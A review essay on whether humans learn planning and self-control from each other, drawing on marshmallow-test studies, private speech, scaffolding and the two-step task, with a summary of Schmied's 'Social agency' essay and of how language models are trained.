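# Culturally transmitted planning in humans and what it implies for agency in language models

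## What planning is, and the claim that people learn it from each other

Planning is choosing actions by first considering what they would lead to. People do it when they save for a house, pack for a journey or work out the order in which to cook a dinner. How people become able to plan is disputed. One answer is that the human brain contains, or develops by itself, a general ability to plan, which people then apply to whatever they want. Another is that people learn much of their planning from each other, through copying, teaching, talk and schooling. The dispute also bears on artificial intelligence, because language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) learn first from text written by people who plan.

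### Planning, habit and control

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) defines planning as using a model to simulate what possible actions would bring about, and choosing the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cook deciding what to serve friends rates a good soufflé at 10, a good stew at 7 and any ruined dish at 0. If the soufflé succeeds 60% of the time and the stew 95%, their expected values are 6 and 6.65, so the stew is the better choice. Few cooks do this calculation, but one who pictures a flat soufflé and changes the menu has still planned.

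The model has to be causal, because a statistical link is enough for forecasting but not for choosing what to do. Smoke predicts fire, as Ho and colleagues note, without causing it. Similarly, steamed-up windows predict that the rice is nearly done, but steaming up the windows would not cook it.

Psychologists usually contrast planning with habit, in which a person repeats whatever has worked best before without predicting what will follow. Habit needs only a stored score for each action in each situation, which rises when reward follows and falls when it doesn't. The alternative, model-based control, is choosing by working through a mental model of what each action causes. One way to tell them apart is to change what the person wants, since habitual actions persist after the person has stopped wanting their outcome. For example, a cook who salts by habit will salt the stew even for a guest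 on a low-salt diet. But there is no sharp line between the two. Many habits began as plans and became automatic with repetition, and people rely on habit more as the situation comes to resemble earlier ones, so doing something smoothly is poor evidence that a person planned it at the time.

Deliberate planning is planning in explicit steps, such as naming a goal, splitting it into subgoals and checking progress. *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury* describes a psychological test called the Breakfast Task, in which people cook five foods on a touch screen and try to have them all ready at the same moment while laying a virtual table. Eggs take five and a half minutes, coffee four, sausage three and a half, pancakes three and toast two. Someone planning deliberately works backwards from the end, so they decide to start the eggs immediately, the coffee after a minute and a half, the sausage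 at two minutes, the pancakes at two and a half and the toast at three and a half. They then have to remember to start each food on time. Doherty, Barker and colleagues (2015) built a similar test on a tablet in *The cooking task*. One of their measures was how long people paused food midway, reasoning that an accurate plan shouldn't need repairs.

Remembering, waiting and changing course are part of executive function, the control of thought and action to reach a goal. Researchers usually test it as inhibition (the cook stays at the stove instead of joining the people laughing next door), working memory (the cook remembers to put the rice on at twenty to eight) and switching between rules or tasks (the cook serves fruit because the tart has burnt). *Assessment Tools for Executive Function and Adaptive Function Following Brain Pathology* describes the psychologist Adele Diamond's scheme,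 in which people combine these three core functions to build planning, a "higher" function.

Not everybody accepts the scheme. Tasks with very different content activate similar brain regions, which suggests a shared system. But *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function* reports a complaint that the scheme is circular, because saying that a child's inhibition has grown doesn't explain why the child improved on an inhibition test. Doebel, in *Rethinking Executive Function and Its Development*, goes further and argues that what develops is skill in using control for particular goals, and that knowledge, beliefs, norms and values shape that skill. On this view, a child who won't wait for a sweet may lack a reason to wait as much as the ability. The standard tests can also miss practical difficulties. Doherty and colleagues cite a study in which people with head injuries matched a control group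 on standard tests but did worse at cooking a real meal. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The cultural construction of "executive function"* that nearly all the data on children come from industrialised societies with universal schooling.

### How a skill gets from one person to another

Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviour or skill between people by imitation, teaching, language or shared practice. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, sorts it into routes by who learns from whom. The cook may have learned from a parent to lay out the ingredients first (vertical), from a teacher to read a recipe through before starting (oblique), and from a flatmate of the same age to write a timetable (horizontal). On all these routes, many interactions, often with many people over years, gradually bring a learner's ways of thinking closer to those of the people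 nearby.

Imitation and speech can pass on different things. Imitation can pass on a step without the reason for it. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* reviews experiments in which infants tap a box before opening it because an adult did, even when the tapping makes no difference. Speech can convey the reason for a step or only the instruction to do it. According to *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, Chinese parents and teachers give children many instructions such as "pay attention", which gives the children a lot of practice in self-control.

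Selective social learning means copying people who do well rather than others, so that better methods spread. For example, a cook copies the friend whose dinners arrive on time. Heyes thinks most such selectivity, in both animals and people, arises simply because learners pay more attention to some individuals than to others and so learn more from them. There is evidence of people following an explicit rule, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet, only from about age four or five.

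Writing lets people learn from others they never meet, and language models are trained on writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, places such models in a line of inventions, including language itself, through which people learn from the experience of others. *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), documents every stage of building one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text, mostly from web pages and other existing documents. It then trains on a further 100 billion tokens, including some written-out reasoning, to strengthen its mathematics, code and general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token prediction to pairs of a prompt and a good response. Preference training then uses pairs of a chosen and a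 rejected answer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. In the type used for Olmo 3, a fixed rule can do the scoring, for instance by checking whether a sum is right, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Some of the later training material is generated by machines, so not everything in the finished model comes straight from people.

### Three different claims

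"People learn to plan from each other" can mean at least three things. The capacity claim is that people learn from others to look ahead at all. The methods claim is that they learn methods of planning from others, such as making lists, working backwards from a deadline, or splitting a job into parts. The occasions claim is that they learn from others when to plan and for what. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, but one can be true when the others are false. The cook may have been born able to foresee a burnt stew, learned to write a timetable from a flatmate, and picked up from friends the idea that supper is worth a timetable.

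The capacity claim can be tested on those with little or no chance to learn from others, such as animals, infants, and people facing a kind of problem that nobody has shown them. If they choose actions by their expected outcomes in a new situation, where no old habit would help, then at least some looking ahead doesn't have to be taught. Heyes offers a general test, which is whether a learner's surroundings contain enough information to account for the skill. If they don't, genes must supply the rest. Culture is the better explanation when the information is sufficient and the skill varies with what people could only have got through cultural learning.

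Heyes's book also has a thought experiment, which VoxEU's *Cognitive engineers, not choice architects* quotes, about a disaster that reduces a human group to a few isolated survivors. Every child born afterwards would still have a mental ability that is an instinct, but the group could permanently lose one that depends on culture. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers compare ages, groups, populations and species instead.

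The claim about methods is easier to test, because experimenters can teach a method. They can teach a randomly chosen group of children to work backwards, leave the others untaught, and then give both groups an unfamiliar task. If people in one place share a pointless step that people elsewhere leave out, that also suggests copying, because they probably didn't each derive the step from the demands of the task. Independent invention would count against the claim, for example if cooks who had never seen a timetable kept coming up with one.

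To test the claim that people learn from each other when to plan, a researcher has to compare people who are equally skilled at planning but keep different company. Many people plan a dinner to the minute but never plan for retirement. Evidence that this pattern follows what their friends and relatives treat as worth planning would support the claim, while evidence that it follows the stakes and novelty of the situation, regardless of what others around them do, would weaken it. Similarity between parents and children is weak evidence because parents who plan pass on their genes as well as their example.

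### The strong thesis: "Social agency"

The boldest version of this claim comes from *Social agency*, an essay that Elias Schmied wrote in January 2023 and posted, with additions, in 2026. Schmied (2026) holds that what people call planning, at least over long periods, is "a bunch of superficial, distinct, socially learned behaviors", with no general planning algorithm behind them. On this view, people learn a stock of patterns from others, and different situations trigger different patterns.

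The essay disputes the view that agency develops as reflexes generalise into heuristics, and heuristics into a general planner. On this view, a toddler who jerks a hand back from a hot pan later learns to be careful around stoves, and eventually acquires a general procedure for working out what leads to what, which can be used to plan a dinner or a career. Schmied guesses that several camps in AI safety hold this view, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, and the proponents of shard theory, which explains an agent's values as the product of many small learned drives.

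Schmied's main example comes from Steven Byrnes, who writes about how brains and brain-like AI form goals. In it, someone who once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, orders another well ahead of time. On the general-planner reading, the brain has built a predictive model of the world, and the first bite marked the idea of eating this cake as good. Each later thought that brings the cake closer then produces a small internal reward. These rewards lead the person from idle musing to a far-fetched scheme, and then to a workable plan to order the cake from a bakery.

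Schmied reads the same behaviour quite differently. Only the eating is vivid in the person's mind. The rest is a sentence picked up from other people, roughly that food arrives if you order it, plus a learned link between thinking about food and ordering early, or perhaps a self-image as someone disciplined enough to wait. Schmied likes cake just as much and has never once thought of ordering food a week ahead. (The essay adds that a brain would struggle to learn the connection from a reward that comes a week late.)

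The second example is a school-leaver choosing a college. Schmied thinks the average teenager looks at colleges because that is the normal thing to do, or because the kind of person they want to be would do it, though an observer could describe this as pursuing long-term goals. Schmied says all human behaviour is like this, "just in more subtle ways."

Schmied argues that people look so much like agents with goals because of cultural selection. Over thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of years, patterns that happened to be goal-directed made the people who followed them more successful, success brought them status, and others copied them. The essay's modern example is the startup founder, a high-status role that comes with a ready-made story about pursuing a goal.

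Most of the support for this claim is introspective. In August and September 2022, Schmied tried to notice what was happening at each impulse that looked like long-term planning, and found only simple patterns triggered by the thoughts of the moment. Not all readers who tried the same exercise found the same thing. One, commenting on Schmied's post of the essay, described getting a British visa, which involved choosing the category, working back from travel dates to a graduation date, reading about past applications, and writing for officials who mark against a rubric. Schmied replied that a person becomes this sort of planner through wanting to be diligent or clever, and that even "I need a visa" began as words that the brain kept for a social reason. This reply addresses where the patterns came from, but leaves open whether the reader, having learned them, was looking ahead.

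Another reader said that anyone locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at solitaire. Schmied agreed, and also agreed that learning alone in this way may need quick feedback. The thesis therefore includes the methods and occasions claims in full, but includes the capacity claim only for planning that reaches well beyond the here and now.

Schmied hedges the essay in other ways. Schmied says it leaves out qualifications on purpose to get the point across, and professes to "barely know anything about the relevant fields." In a footnote, Schmied allows that some people do some working backwards from a goal. The largest concession is that people can imagine how a dream job would feel, want it, and fill in the steps that lead there. Schmied therefore accepts that people develop some general planning, but disputes the order, putting "social stories first,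 general-ish planning out of that". The essay then draws conclusions about AI, mostly reassuring ones.

### Heyes's milder theory

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes an argument similar to Schmied's but less radical. Most people accept that culture supplies the contents of thought, such as beliefs and recipes. Heyes argues that it also builds some of the mental mechanisms we use to think. Her main example is reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for us to have evolved genes specifically for reading, yet literate adults have dedicated brain mechanisms for turning script into speech. These mechanisms develop through general-purpose learning, with lessons, feedback and encouragement from other people.

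Heyes extends the argument to selective social learning, imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and feel). *The cultural evolution of teaching* extends it to teaching. Heyes argues that these mechanisms of cultural learning spread because the people who had them attracted more students, not only because they had more children. Evolutionary psychologists and most theorists of cultural evolution had assumed that people inherit the mechanisms genetically.

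Heyes thinks genes also play a real role. What she calls the genetic starter kit makes humans friendlier than their primate ancestors, draws newborns to faces and voices, and expands general learning and executive control. She attributes a good deal of human executive function to nurture and culture, but some of it to evolution as well. As evidence, she cites the prefrontal cortex, which is central to executive control and is disproportionately larger and better connected in humans than in chimpanzees.

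Planning is not one of the book's case studies. Someone could accept the whole theory and still think that the cook was born with the basis for self-control and foresight, and learned from other people mainly how to use them.

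## How children learn from others when to wait and when to persist

Most experiments on how children learn self-control from other people use some version of the marshmallow test. An adult puts a marshmallow in front of a child, promises a second one if the child hasn't eaten the first when the adult returns, and leaves the room, usually for up to fifteen minutes. Psychologists call holding out for the larger reward "delay of gratification." How long a child waits depends both on the child's ability to wait and on whether the child thinks waiting is worth it, which children learn partly from other people.

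*Adaptive habits* (Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that would turn such ideas into lasting self-control. A child first decides, often unconsciously, whether using executive function is worth the effort in a given situation. The decision depends partly on what other people are doing and what has earned praise before. A child who repeatedly decides that it is worth the effort in the same setting forms a habit of using executive function there. The habit makes using it feel like less work, so the child is more likely to use it next time.

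One example is a pair of children who score differently on tests of executive function. One goes to preschool and plays puzzle games on a tablet, and so is used to following an adult's arbitrary instructions. The other does household chores alone, which means switching between jobs and keeping several goals in mind. The second child may have as much executive function as the first but still do worse on an abstract test, because they have had little reason to use it on such tasks.

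### Following the group

Albert Bandura and Walter Mischel reported in 1965 that children adjust how long they wait for a reward after watching an adult wait. Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, tested whether just hearing about other children also changes how long they wait. They gave 90 American children, mostly aged 3 and 4, a green T-shirt each and told them they were in the green group. Before the marshmallow test, a third of the children heard that the green group had waited for two marshmallows and the orange group hadn't. Another third heard the reverse, and the rest heard nothing about what either group had done. The median waits were 15 minutes (the maximum), 9.5 minutes and 3 minutes, respectively.

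The comparison Doebel and Munakata had registered in advance, between the first two conditions, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07, against the usual threshold of .05). So they ran a second experiment with 87 children, this time telling each child that the green group liked the same animals, food and toys as they did. The median wait was 15 minutes for children whose group had waited and 5.8 minutes for those whose group hadn't, a significant difference (p = .015). Afterwards the children heard stories about unfamiliar children who belonged to neither group. Children whose group had waited preferred the patient character 74% of the time, against 53% for the others. They seem to have picked up the view that waiting is good, as well as a wish to match their group.

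Surprisingly, children in the first experiment who heard that their own group had *not* waited did not give up sooner than children who heard no story. Doebel and Munakata suggest that children already valued waiting and needed only some support to do it. Another possibility is that hearing about any children who had managed to wait was encouraging, since both stories included some.

The same effect has been found in another country and on a different task. In *Group Influences on Children’s Delay of Gratification*, Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues gave 106 children at a Japanese kindergarten six choices between one sticker now and three at the end of the session. Children chose to wait 59% of the time if their group had waited and 43% if it hadn't. Half of them had first done puzzles with a supposed partner, seen only in a photograph, who was then shown as a member of the other group. These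 children felt less attached to their own group but followed its example just as much. In the second American experiment, by contrast, only children who favoured their own group followed it, though that analysis was exploratory and included just 24 children who didn't favour their own group. So it's unclear whether children must feel they belong to a group before they copy it.

According to Niebaum and colleagues, children also wait longer when they expect their teacher or classmates to find out how long they waited, and when another child's reward depends on them.

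### Learning whether waiting and effort pay off

A child offered a second marshmallow for waiting has reason to wait only if it is likely to come. In 2013 Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin reported that children were much less likely to wait for an adult who had earlier failed to bring promised art supplies. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, extended the experiment with 75 children aged 3 and 4. An experimenter offered each child some worn crayons, or a better set from next door if the child could wait, and then made a similar offer with stickers. She brought the better supplies both times for 25 of the children, 18 of whom (72%) later waited the full fifteen minutes for a second marshmallow. For another 25 she came back without them and apologised, and 10 of those children (40%) waited the full time.

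The experimenter told the last 25 children that she was keeping the best supplies for herself, then returned with another set that they could use. Although they had received something for waiting, only 7 of them (28%) waited for the marshmallow. This suggests that children respond to how an adult treats them as well as to how likely they are to get the reward. Broken promises made children share fewer paper coins with the experimenter, but did not affect whether they asked her where an object was hidden or believed her answer.

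Mischel, who devised the original test, objected to using such results to reinterpret his own. According to EBSCO's *Stanford marshmallow experiment*, he replied that the children in his studies knew the person making the offer and could see the treats throughout, so they had no reason to doubt the offer. If he was right, distrust can shorten a child's wait, but it doesn't explain why some children in his studies waited longer than others.

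In the promise experiments, a child who stops waiting has learned that the adult is unreliable, but hasn't copied a behaviour or taken up a custom. The experiments are therefore good evidence that children weigh whether self-control is worthwhile, but weak evidence that it passes from one person to another.

Experiments on persistence come closer to showing transmission, because the adult does what the child may then do. Leonard and Schulz, in *If at First You Don’t Succeed*, found that preschoolers persisted more at a task after watching an adult persist, but only if the adult succeeded. The Society for Research in Child Development reported a later, larger study, led by Julia Leonard, of 520 children aged 4 and 5. Children gave up sooner on tasks at which they had seen adults fail. They persisted longer when adults succeeded, showed effort and talked about its value.

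Infants also seem to try harder after watching an adult persist. Scientific American's *If at First You Don't Succeed, Show Your Baby Again* describes experiments in which some infants watched an adult struggle to reach a goal. When given their own task, which involved pressing a button, these infants pressed it more than those who hadn't seen the adult work hard, and a repeat of the experiment gave similar results. The effect was smaller but still present when the adult avoided eye contact and talked to herself in an ordinary voice, as adults usually do when they are struggling with something.

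These children copied adults' effort mainly when it succeeded, whereas mimicry alone would have led them to persist whether or not the adults succeeded. This is selective social learning on a small scale. The effect was weaker without eye contact, which also fits Heyes's suggestion that much of this selectivity comes from where learners direct their attention.

### From repetition to habit

In the next step of the loop, repeated control becomes habitual. Some of the evidence comes from single laboratory sessions. Psychologists distinguish proactive control, or preparing before control is needed, from reactive control, or dealing with a problem once it arises. Five-year-olds mostly react. But when experimenters made reacting harder in a rule-switching game, the children prepared instead, and they kept preparing after the game changed back. Similarly, adults rewarded for choosing harder mental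 tasks keep choosing harder ones after the rewards stop, even among tasks that were never rewarded.

To study habits that take years to form, researchers have to compare children who grew up with different customs. In Japan, people usually wait to eat until everyone has food and has said *itadakimasu*, roughly "I humbly receive". Children also wait this way for snacks at school, and often can't have sweets until a set time of day. American children more often wait to open presents, which may sit under a Christmas tree for days or stay wrapped until the end of a birthday party. Yanaoka, Michaelson and colleagues (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, predicted that these customs would affect how long children waited in the marshmallow test. They tested 80 children in Japan and 58 in the United States, all aged 4 or 5, with either marshmallows or small wrapped toys. The median waits, in minutes, were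 as follows.

| | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| United States | 3.7 | 14.5 |

If the children of one country had more self-control in general, they should have waited longer for both rewards. Differences within Japan also fit the habit explanation. Children whose parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat waited longer for the marshmallow (a correlation of .57), but the correlation with waiting for the gift was weak enough that it could be due to chance (.20).

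The evidence for the American half of the pattern is weaker. Among American children, the correlation between eating habits and waiting for food was weak (.26) and not significant, and nobody measured their habits of waiting for gifts. They also said they liked opening gifts more than eating marshmallows, which could have made them wait longer for a second gift or open the first one sooner.

Children in both countries who took breaches of social rules more seriously tended to wait longer. *The Motivational Aspect of Children's Delayed Gratification* reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The 7-year-olds who cared most about tradition and security were more likely to take the smaller reward immediately, while those who cared more about getting ahead were more likely to wait. Perhaps rule-minded children wait where waiting is the custom, and otherwise prefer the safety of an immediate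 reward.

Other comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because they use only one kind of reward or don't link the reward to a custom. In 2018 Lamm and colleagues reported that Nso children in rural Cameroon waited longer for a second treat than children in a German city. Children tended to wait longer if their parents attached more importance to respect for elders. This fits with parents passing on a habit of waiting, but Nso and German families differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which differences matter.

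Ding, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Waiting for the better reward*, compared 75 Chinese and 61 British children aged 3 to 5. A rotating tray carried stickers towards the child, one arriving after five seconds and another after fifteen. The Chinese children did better overall in the experiment that varied whether they could see the rewards. However, the task was a weak test of patience because the second sticker took only ten seconds longer to arrive.

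According to the same paper, children born in the 2000s wait about two minutes longer, on average, than children did in the 1960s. Genes can't have changed much in fifty years, so the cause must be something in children's surroundings, though not necessarily something they learned from other people.

Ernst, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual and Bicultural*, tested 189 children aged about 4 to 8 from three groups: children in the United States who spoke only English, children in the United States who spoke Korean and English, and children in South Korea who spoke only Korean. The children could ring a bell to get two treats immediately, or wait up to fifteen minutes to get ten. The children in Korea waited least, with a median of 11.3 minutes, compared with 13.3 for the bilingual children and 15 for the English speakers. One might have expected the children in Korea to wait longest,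 because Koreans traditionally don't start eating until the eldest person has taken a bite. After adjusting for age and vocabulary, both American groups were more likely than the Korean one to last the full time.

Ernst and colleagues speculate that the Korean custom didn't apply, because the adult offered a choice and no elder was eating. But the children in Yanaoka's study also got a choice from an adult, who then left the room, and the Japanese children still waited for food. The explanation therefore requires the Japanese habit to depend less on company than the Korean one. That is plausible, since Japanese children also wait until a set time of day for sweets, but nobody has tested it. Differences in family income or schooling could also have affected the result, and many children reached the fifteen-minute limit, so we don't know how long they could have waited. Most importantly, Ernst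 and colleagues used only one kind of reward, so they couldn't test for the reversal that made the Japanese and American results persuasive, in which the group that waited longer for food waited less time for gifts.

Waiting may mean different things in different cultures. Niebaum and colleagues cite research in which Yucatec Mayan children left the room during delay tasks because they didn't want to sit doing nothing. An experimenter who measured only how long the children waited would record this as a lack of self-control.

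The last step in the loop, that habits make self-control less effortful, has the weakest evidence. In Yanaoka's study, parents' ratings of how well their children could inhibit impulses predicted how long Japanese children waited for gifts but not for food, perhaps because the habit of waiting at meals made inhibition less necessary. However, the overall test of whether this relationship differed across countries and rewards was not significant. Adults with strong habits of eating well, exercising and sleeping enough say that avoiding unhealthy behaviour takes them less effort. Students with stronger study habits get better grades, but researchers haven't measured whether studying feels easier to them.

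Niebaum and colleagues conclude that familiar routines feel effortless because people have practised them so much, but still depend on executive function. People with damage to the frontal lobes, for example, struggle to make breakfast however many times they have made it before.

### Capacity or willingness?

Many programmes try to train children's executive function, including computer games that drill working memory, music lessons, martial arts and mindfulness. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that the benefits barely extend beyond tasks that are identical or very similar to the ones the children practised. If executive function were a general capacity that grew with exercise, practising it on one task should also help with less similar ones. There are occasional exceptions, such as a study cited by Ding and colleagues in which six to eight weeks of small-group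 games at school improved children's delay of gratification. Gains in school achievement have been especially hard to produce.

Someone who believes in capacities can accept this, because a real capacity may still be hard to train, just as adult height doesn't respond to stretching. Executive function improves reliably with age, and differences between children are fairly stable and predict how they do later in life. In the experiment on broken promises, 4-year-olds waited about three minutes longer than 3-year-olds, controlling for how the experimenter had treated them. Niebaum and colleagues don't dispute any of this, and offer their framework as an addition to the idea of capacity.

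They do dispute the idea that scores reflect capacity alone. On their account, a child who spends weeks on a memory game forms a habit of concentrating on memory games. The training doesn't change whether the child thinks homework is worth concentrating on, so homework doesn't improve. *Rethinking Executive Function and Its Development* leads to a similar expectation for a different reason. If executive function consists of skills in using control for particular goals, a child who practises stopping a button press whenever a light turns red gets better at that. Finishing a page of sums involves a different goal, different knowledge and perhaps a belief about whether children like them are good at sums, and the training supplies none of these.

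The failure of training therefore fits both accounts and doesn't help much in choosing between them. It also fits the ordinary fact that practising the piano doesn't improve one's tennis. A further weakness of the adaptive habits framework, which Niebaum and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how similar two situations must be for a habit to carry over. Until someone specifies that, the framework can explain both transfer and its absence.

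Small changes with immediate effects are better evidence for willingness. Niebaum and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults told children aged 4 to 6 to prepare their responses in advance. The children's proactive control rose to the level of 7- to 9-year-olds. Their brains couldn't have matured by three years in that time, so they must already have been able to prepare but, for some reason, hadn't been doing it. Day-to-day variation also supports this explanation. When researchers tested adolescents repeatedly, about half of the variation in scores was within individuals, whose scores changed with their mood and how much they felt they belonged at school. Some of this variation could still reflect capacity, since a tired or hungry child may have less of it.

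It is less certain whether other people can permanently change a child's willingness to wait. The children with green T-shirts took part in a single session, and Doebel and Munakata only suggest that programmes to improve self-control could promote it as a group value. Classroom studies cover longer periods but aren't experiments. In American preschools, the average executive function of a child's classmates predicts how much that child improves over the following years, even after adjusting for teachers and the income level of the class. Researchers have found similar patterns in Ghana and Brazil. Children may be picking up the habits of those around them, or they may find it easier to concentrate in a calmer classroom.

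Of the three claims about learning to plan, these experiments mainly support the occasions claim, that people learn from others when to plan and for what. They deal only with when to exert control, which is one part of planning. The children in the green group heard that others like them had waited, and many then waited the full fifteen minutes without being taught how, so they already had the ability. The marshmallow test also requires little planning, because the adult sets out both options and tells the child what each will lead to.

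The results partly fit Schmied's essay. A four-year-old who waits "because I'm in the green group" resembles Schmied's teenager who looks at colleges because that is the normal thing to do. But children also stop waiting for adults who break promises, and don't copy effort that they have seen fail. They track what waiting and effort are likely to bring, which is more than a socially learned pattern triggered by the right setting.

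## How methods of planning are taught and passed on

A child who has learned to wait may still not know how to get five foods ready at the same time. That takes a method, such as working backwards from mealtime. People could learn such methods from what others tell them, from working beside someone more skilled, or from copying whoever gets the best results.

### From spoken instructions to silent thought

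The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that children learn to direct themselves by taking over the words adults use to direct them. Suppose a father is helping his daughter with a jigsaw. At first he tells her to find the edge pieces before anything else. Later, working alone, she says "edges first" aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech. Over the next few years her private speech fades to muttering and whispering, then eventually becomes silent inner speech. *Task difficulty and private speech in typically developing and at-risk preschool children* gives "stop and think" as an example of an adult's phrase that could go through all these stages.

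The father also fits his help to what his daughter can nearly do alone. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) describes the child as building an internal model of the helper, which can give similar guidance when the child is alone. Children's private speech becomes more abbreviated and more focused on goals as it develops.

Vygotsky thought speech was especially important for planning. In his view, putting an action into words first creates a barrier between impulse and action, and lets children bring "a view of the future" to their present situation. His colleague Alexander Luria studied how this control develops by asking children to squeeze a rubber bulb when one light came on but not when another did. Luria reported that very young children who told themselves aloud not to squeeze often squeezed anyway, as if any speech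 set off the action. Somewhat older children could stop themselves by saying the words, and later they no longer needed to say them aloud. Other researchers have had difficulty reproducing these results.

There is better evidence that children who talk to themselves plan well. Fernyhough and Fradley (2005) gave 46 children aged 5 and 6 a puzzle called the Tower of London, and those who used more private speech solved it faster and more accurately. The puzzle has three disks of different colours and three pegs, which hold up to one, two and three disks. The player must rearrange the disks to match a target, moving one at a time, in as few moves as possible. This takes planning because moving a disk straight to its final place may block another.

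The talking may have helped these children plan, or it may just have accompanied good planning. To find out which, Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, asked 30 English children, aged about 8 to 10, to repeat the word "Monday" once a second while solving the puzzles. This repetition interferes with both private and inner speech. Because any second task can be distracting, the same children also solved puzzles while tapping a foot once a second. If repeating "Monday" impaired their planning more than tapping did, speech was probably contributing to it.

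Repeating "Monday" made no difference in the first experiment, but the videos showed that the children had hardly planned. They made their first move after about three seconds, and took little longer over five-move puzzles than over two-move ones. Young adults in an earlier study had taken about fifteen seconds. Lidstone and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 30 other children had to work out the moves in their heads and say how many they would need before moving the disks. These children solved fewer puzzles while repeating "Monday" than while tapping. While tapping, they talked to themselves on 47% of the puzzles, compared with 7% in the first experiment.

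Losing the use of speech seems to have caused at least some of this drop. On four-move puzzles, the more children talked to themselves while tapping, the more their performance tended to fall when they had to say "Monday" (a correlation of .47). Lidstone and colleagues had predicted such a link only for puzzles of intermediate difficulty, but three-move puzzles could equally count as intermediate and showed no link (−.10). The children also made more mistakes saying "Monday" than tapping, so saying it may have been more distracting.

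Blocking speech can show that children use words while they plan, but not where they got the words. A child who mutters "blue first, then red" may have picked up the habit from a parent or invented it. The experiment also does not show that planning requires speech. Young adults solved a harder version of the puzzle just as accurately while repeating words, and in 2010 Holland and Low also found that blocking speech harmed planning no more than a nonverbal distraction did. People may depend less on speech as they get older, or speech may help only with some puzzles. The experiment therefore supports the later steps in Vygotsky's account, in which children use speech to guide themselves, but does not test the first step.

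### Planning with someone more skilled

Testing the first step requires watching adults help children and then seeing what the children can do alone. In 1976 David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross gave this kind of help its usual name, scaffolding. They studied 30 children aged 3 to 5 building a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks with a tutor's help. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone, gave spoken hints when the child got stuck, and demonstrated a step only if hints failed. The youngest children mainly needed her to keep them interested. The 4-year-olds needed more verbal correction, and the 5-year-olds mostly used her to check their work.

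The tutor did part of the planning for the child. She kept the finished pyramid in mind, reduced the job to parts the child could manage, and pointed out when a piece didn't match what was needed. These are the steps of deliberate planning, and ideally the child takes over more of them as the adult withdraws. But every child in the study had the tutor's help, so the study is more useful as a description of good tutoring than as evidence of its effects.

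Barbara Radziszewska and Barbara Rogoff came closer to measuring the effects by using imaginary errands. Children got a map of a town and a list of things to fetch, and had to draw an efficient route between the shops. Someone who works down the list in order will cross the town again and again, so it helps to look at all the stops before choosing the first.

Their 1991 study, which Hembree (2010) summarises in *Sample Discussion Leader Handout*, involved 60 children aged 9 and 10. A third worked with a parent, a third with a child their age whom the researchers had trained on the task, and a third with an untrained child their age. Each child planned two trips with their partner, each to fetch five items, and then planned one alone. Pairs with a parent drew shorter routes than pairs of children, whether or not one of the children had been trained. Children who had worked with a parent also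 planned more efficiently alone.

Baker-Sennett, Matusov and Rogoff (2008) summarize this study and one from 1988 in *Children planning of classroom plays with adult or child direction*. They explain that pairs of children tended to decide on one item at a time, while adults planned a single route through several destinations. The parents also involved the children in this planning, and children who had taken a more active part tended to do better alone. By contrast, studies of children teaching each other have found that some child tutors do the task for their partner, while others insist that the partner work it out without help.

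The trained children had learned the task beforehand, yet their partners benefited less than children who worked with a parent. To pass on a good method, a partner evidently has to know it, explain it, and let the learner make some of the decisions. Nine-year-olds may not think to do the last two.

This is fairly good evidence that children can learn a method of planning from an adult in two short sessions. But parents differ from classmates in many ways, including how well they know the child and how much the child listens to them, so we can't tell from the comparison which part of their help mattered. Taking part was only correlated with later success, and more able children may have taken a more active part from the start. None of the three groups practised alone, so we don't know how much the children would have improved without a partner.

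### Explaining what leads to what

Adults need instruction too, sometimes even in tasks that look simple. Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task, which *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes as perhaps the most influential test of how people make sequences of decisions. Psychologists designed the task to distinguish model-based control from repeating whatever was rewarded last time.

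Castro-Rodrigues, Akam, Maia and colleagues (2022) used a simple version. A player first chooses between an upper and a lower circle on a screen. A circle on the left or right then lights up, and the player presses a key to select it, which sometimes earns a coin. For half the players, the upper circle leads to the left 80% of the time and to the right 20%, while the lower circle does the opposite. Usually one side is more likely to earn a coin than the other, but which side changes every so often.

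Suppose the player chooses the upper circle, the right-hand circle unexpectedly lights up, and it gives a reward. Someone who repeats whatever was last rewarded will choose the upper circle again. Someone using a model of the task will switch to the lower circle, because it usually leads to the right-hand circle. When the usual circle lights up and gives a reward, both kinds of player make the same choice, so researchers learn most from the unusual trials.

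A few minutes of explanation helped most people more than 900 trials of experience did. At first, nobody told the 67 healthy volunteers how the task worked, and after three sessions of 300 trials each, only 10 showed clear signs of using a model. The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the other 57 and gave the remaining 16 no explanation. In the fourth session, 21 of the 41 used a model, compared with 1 of the 16.

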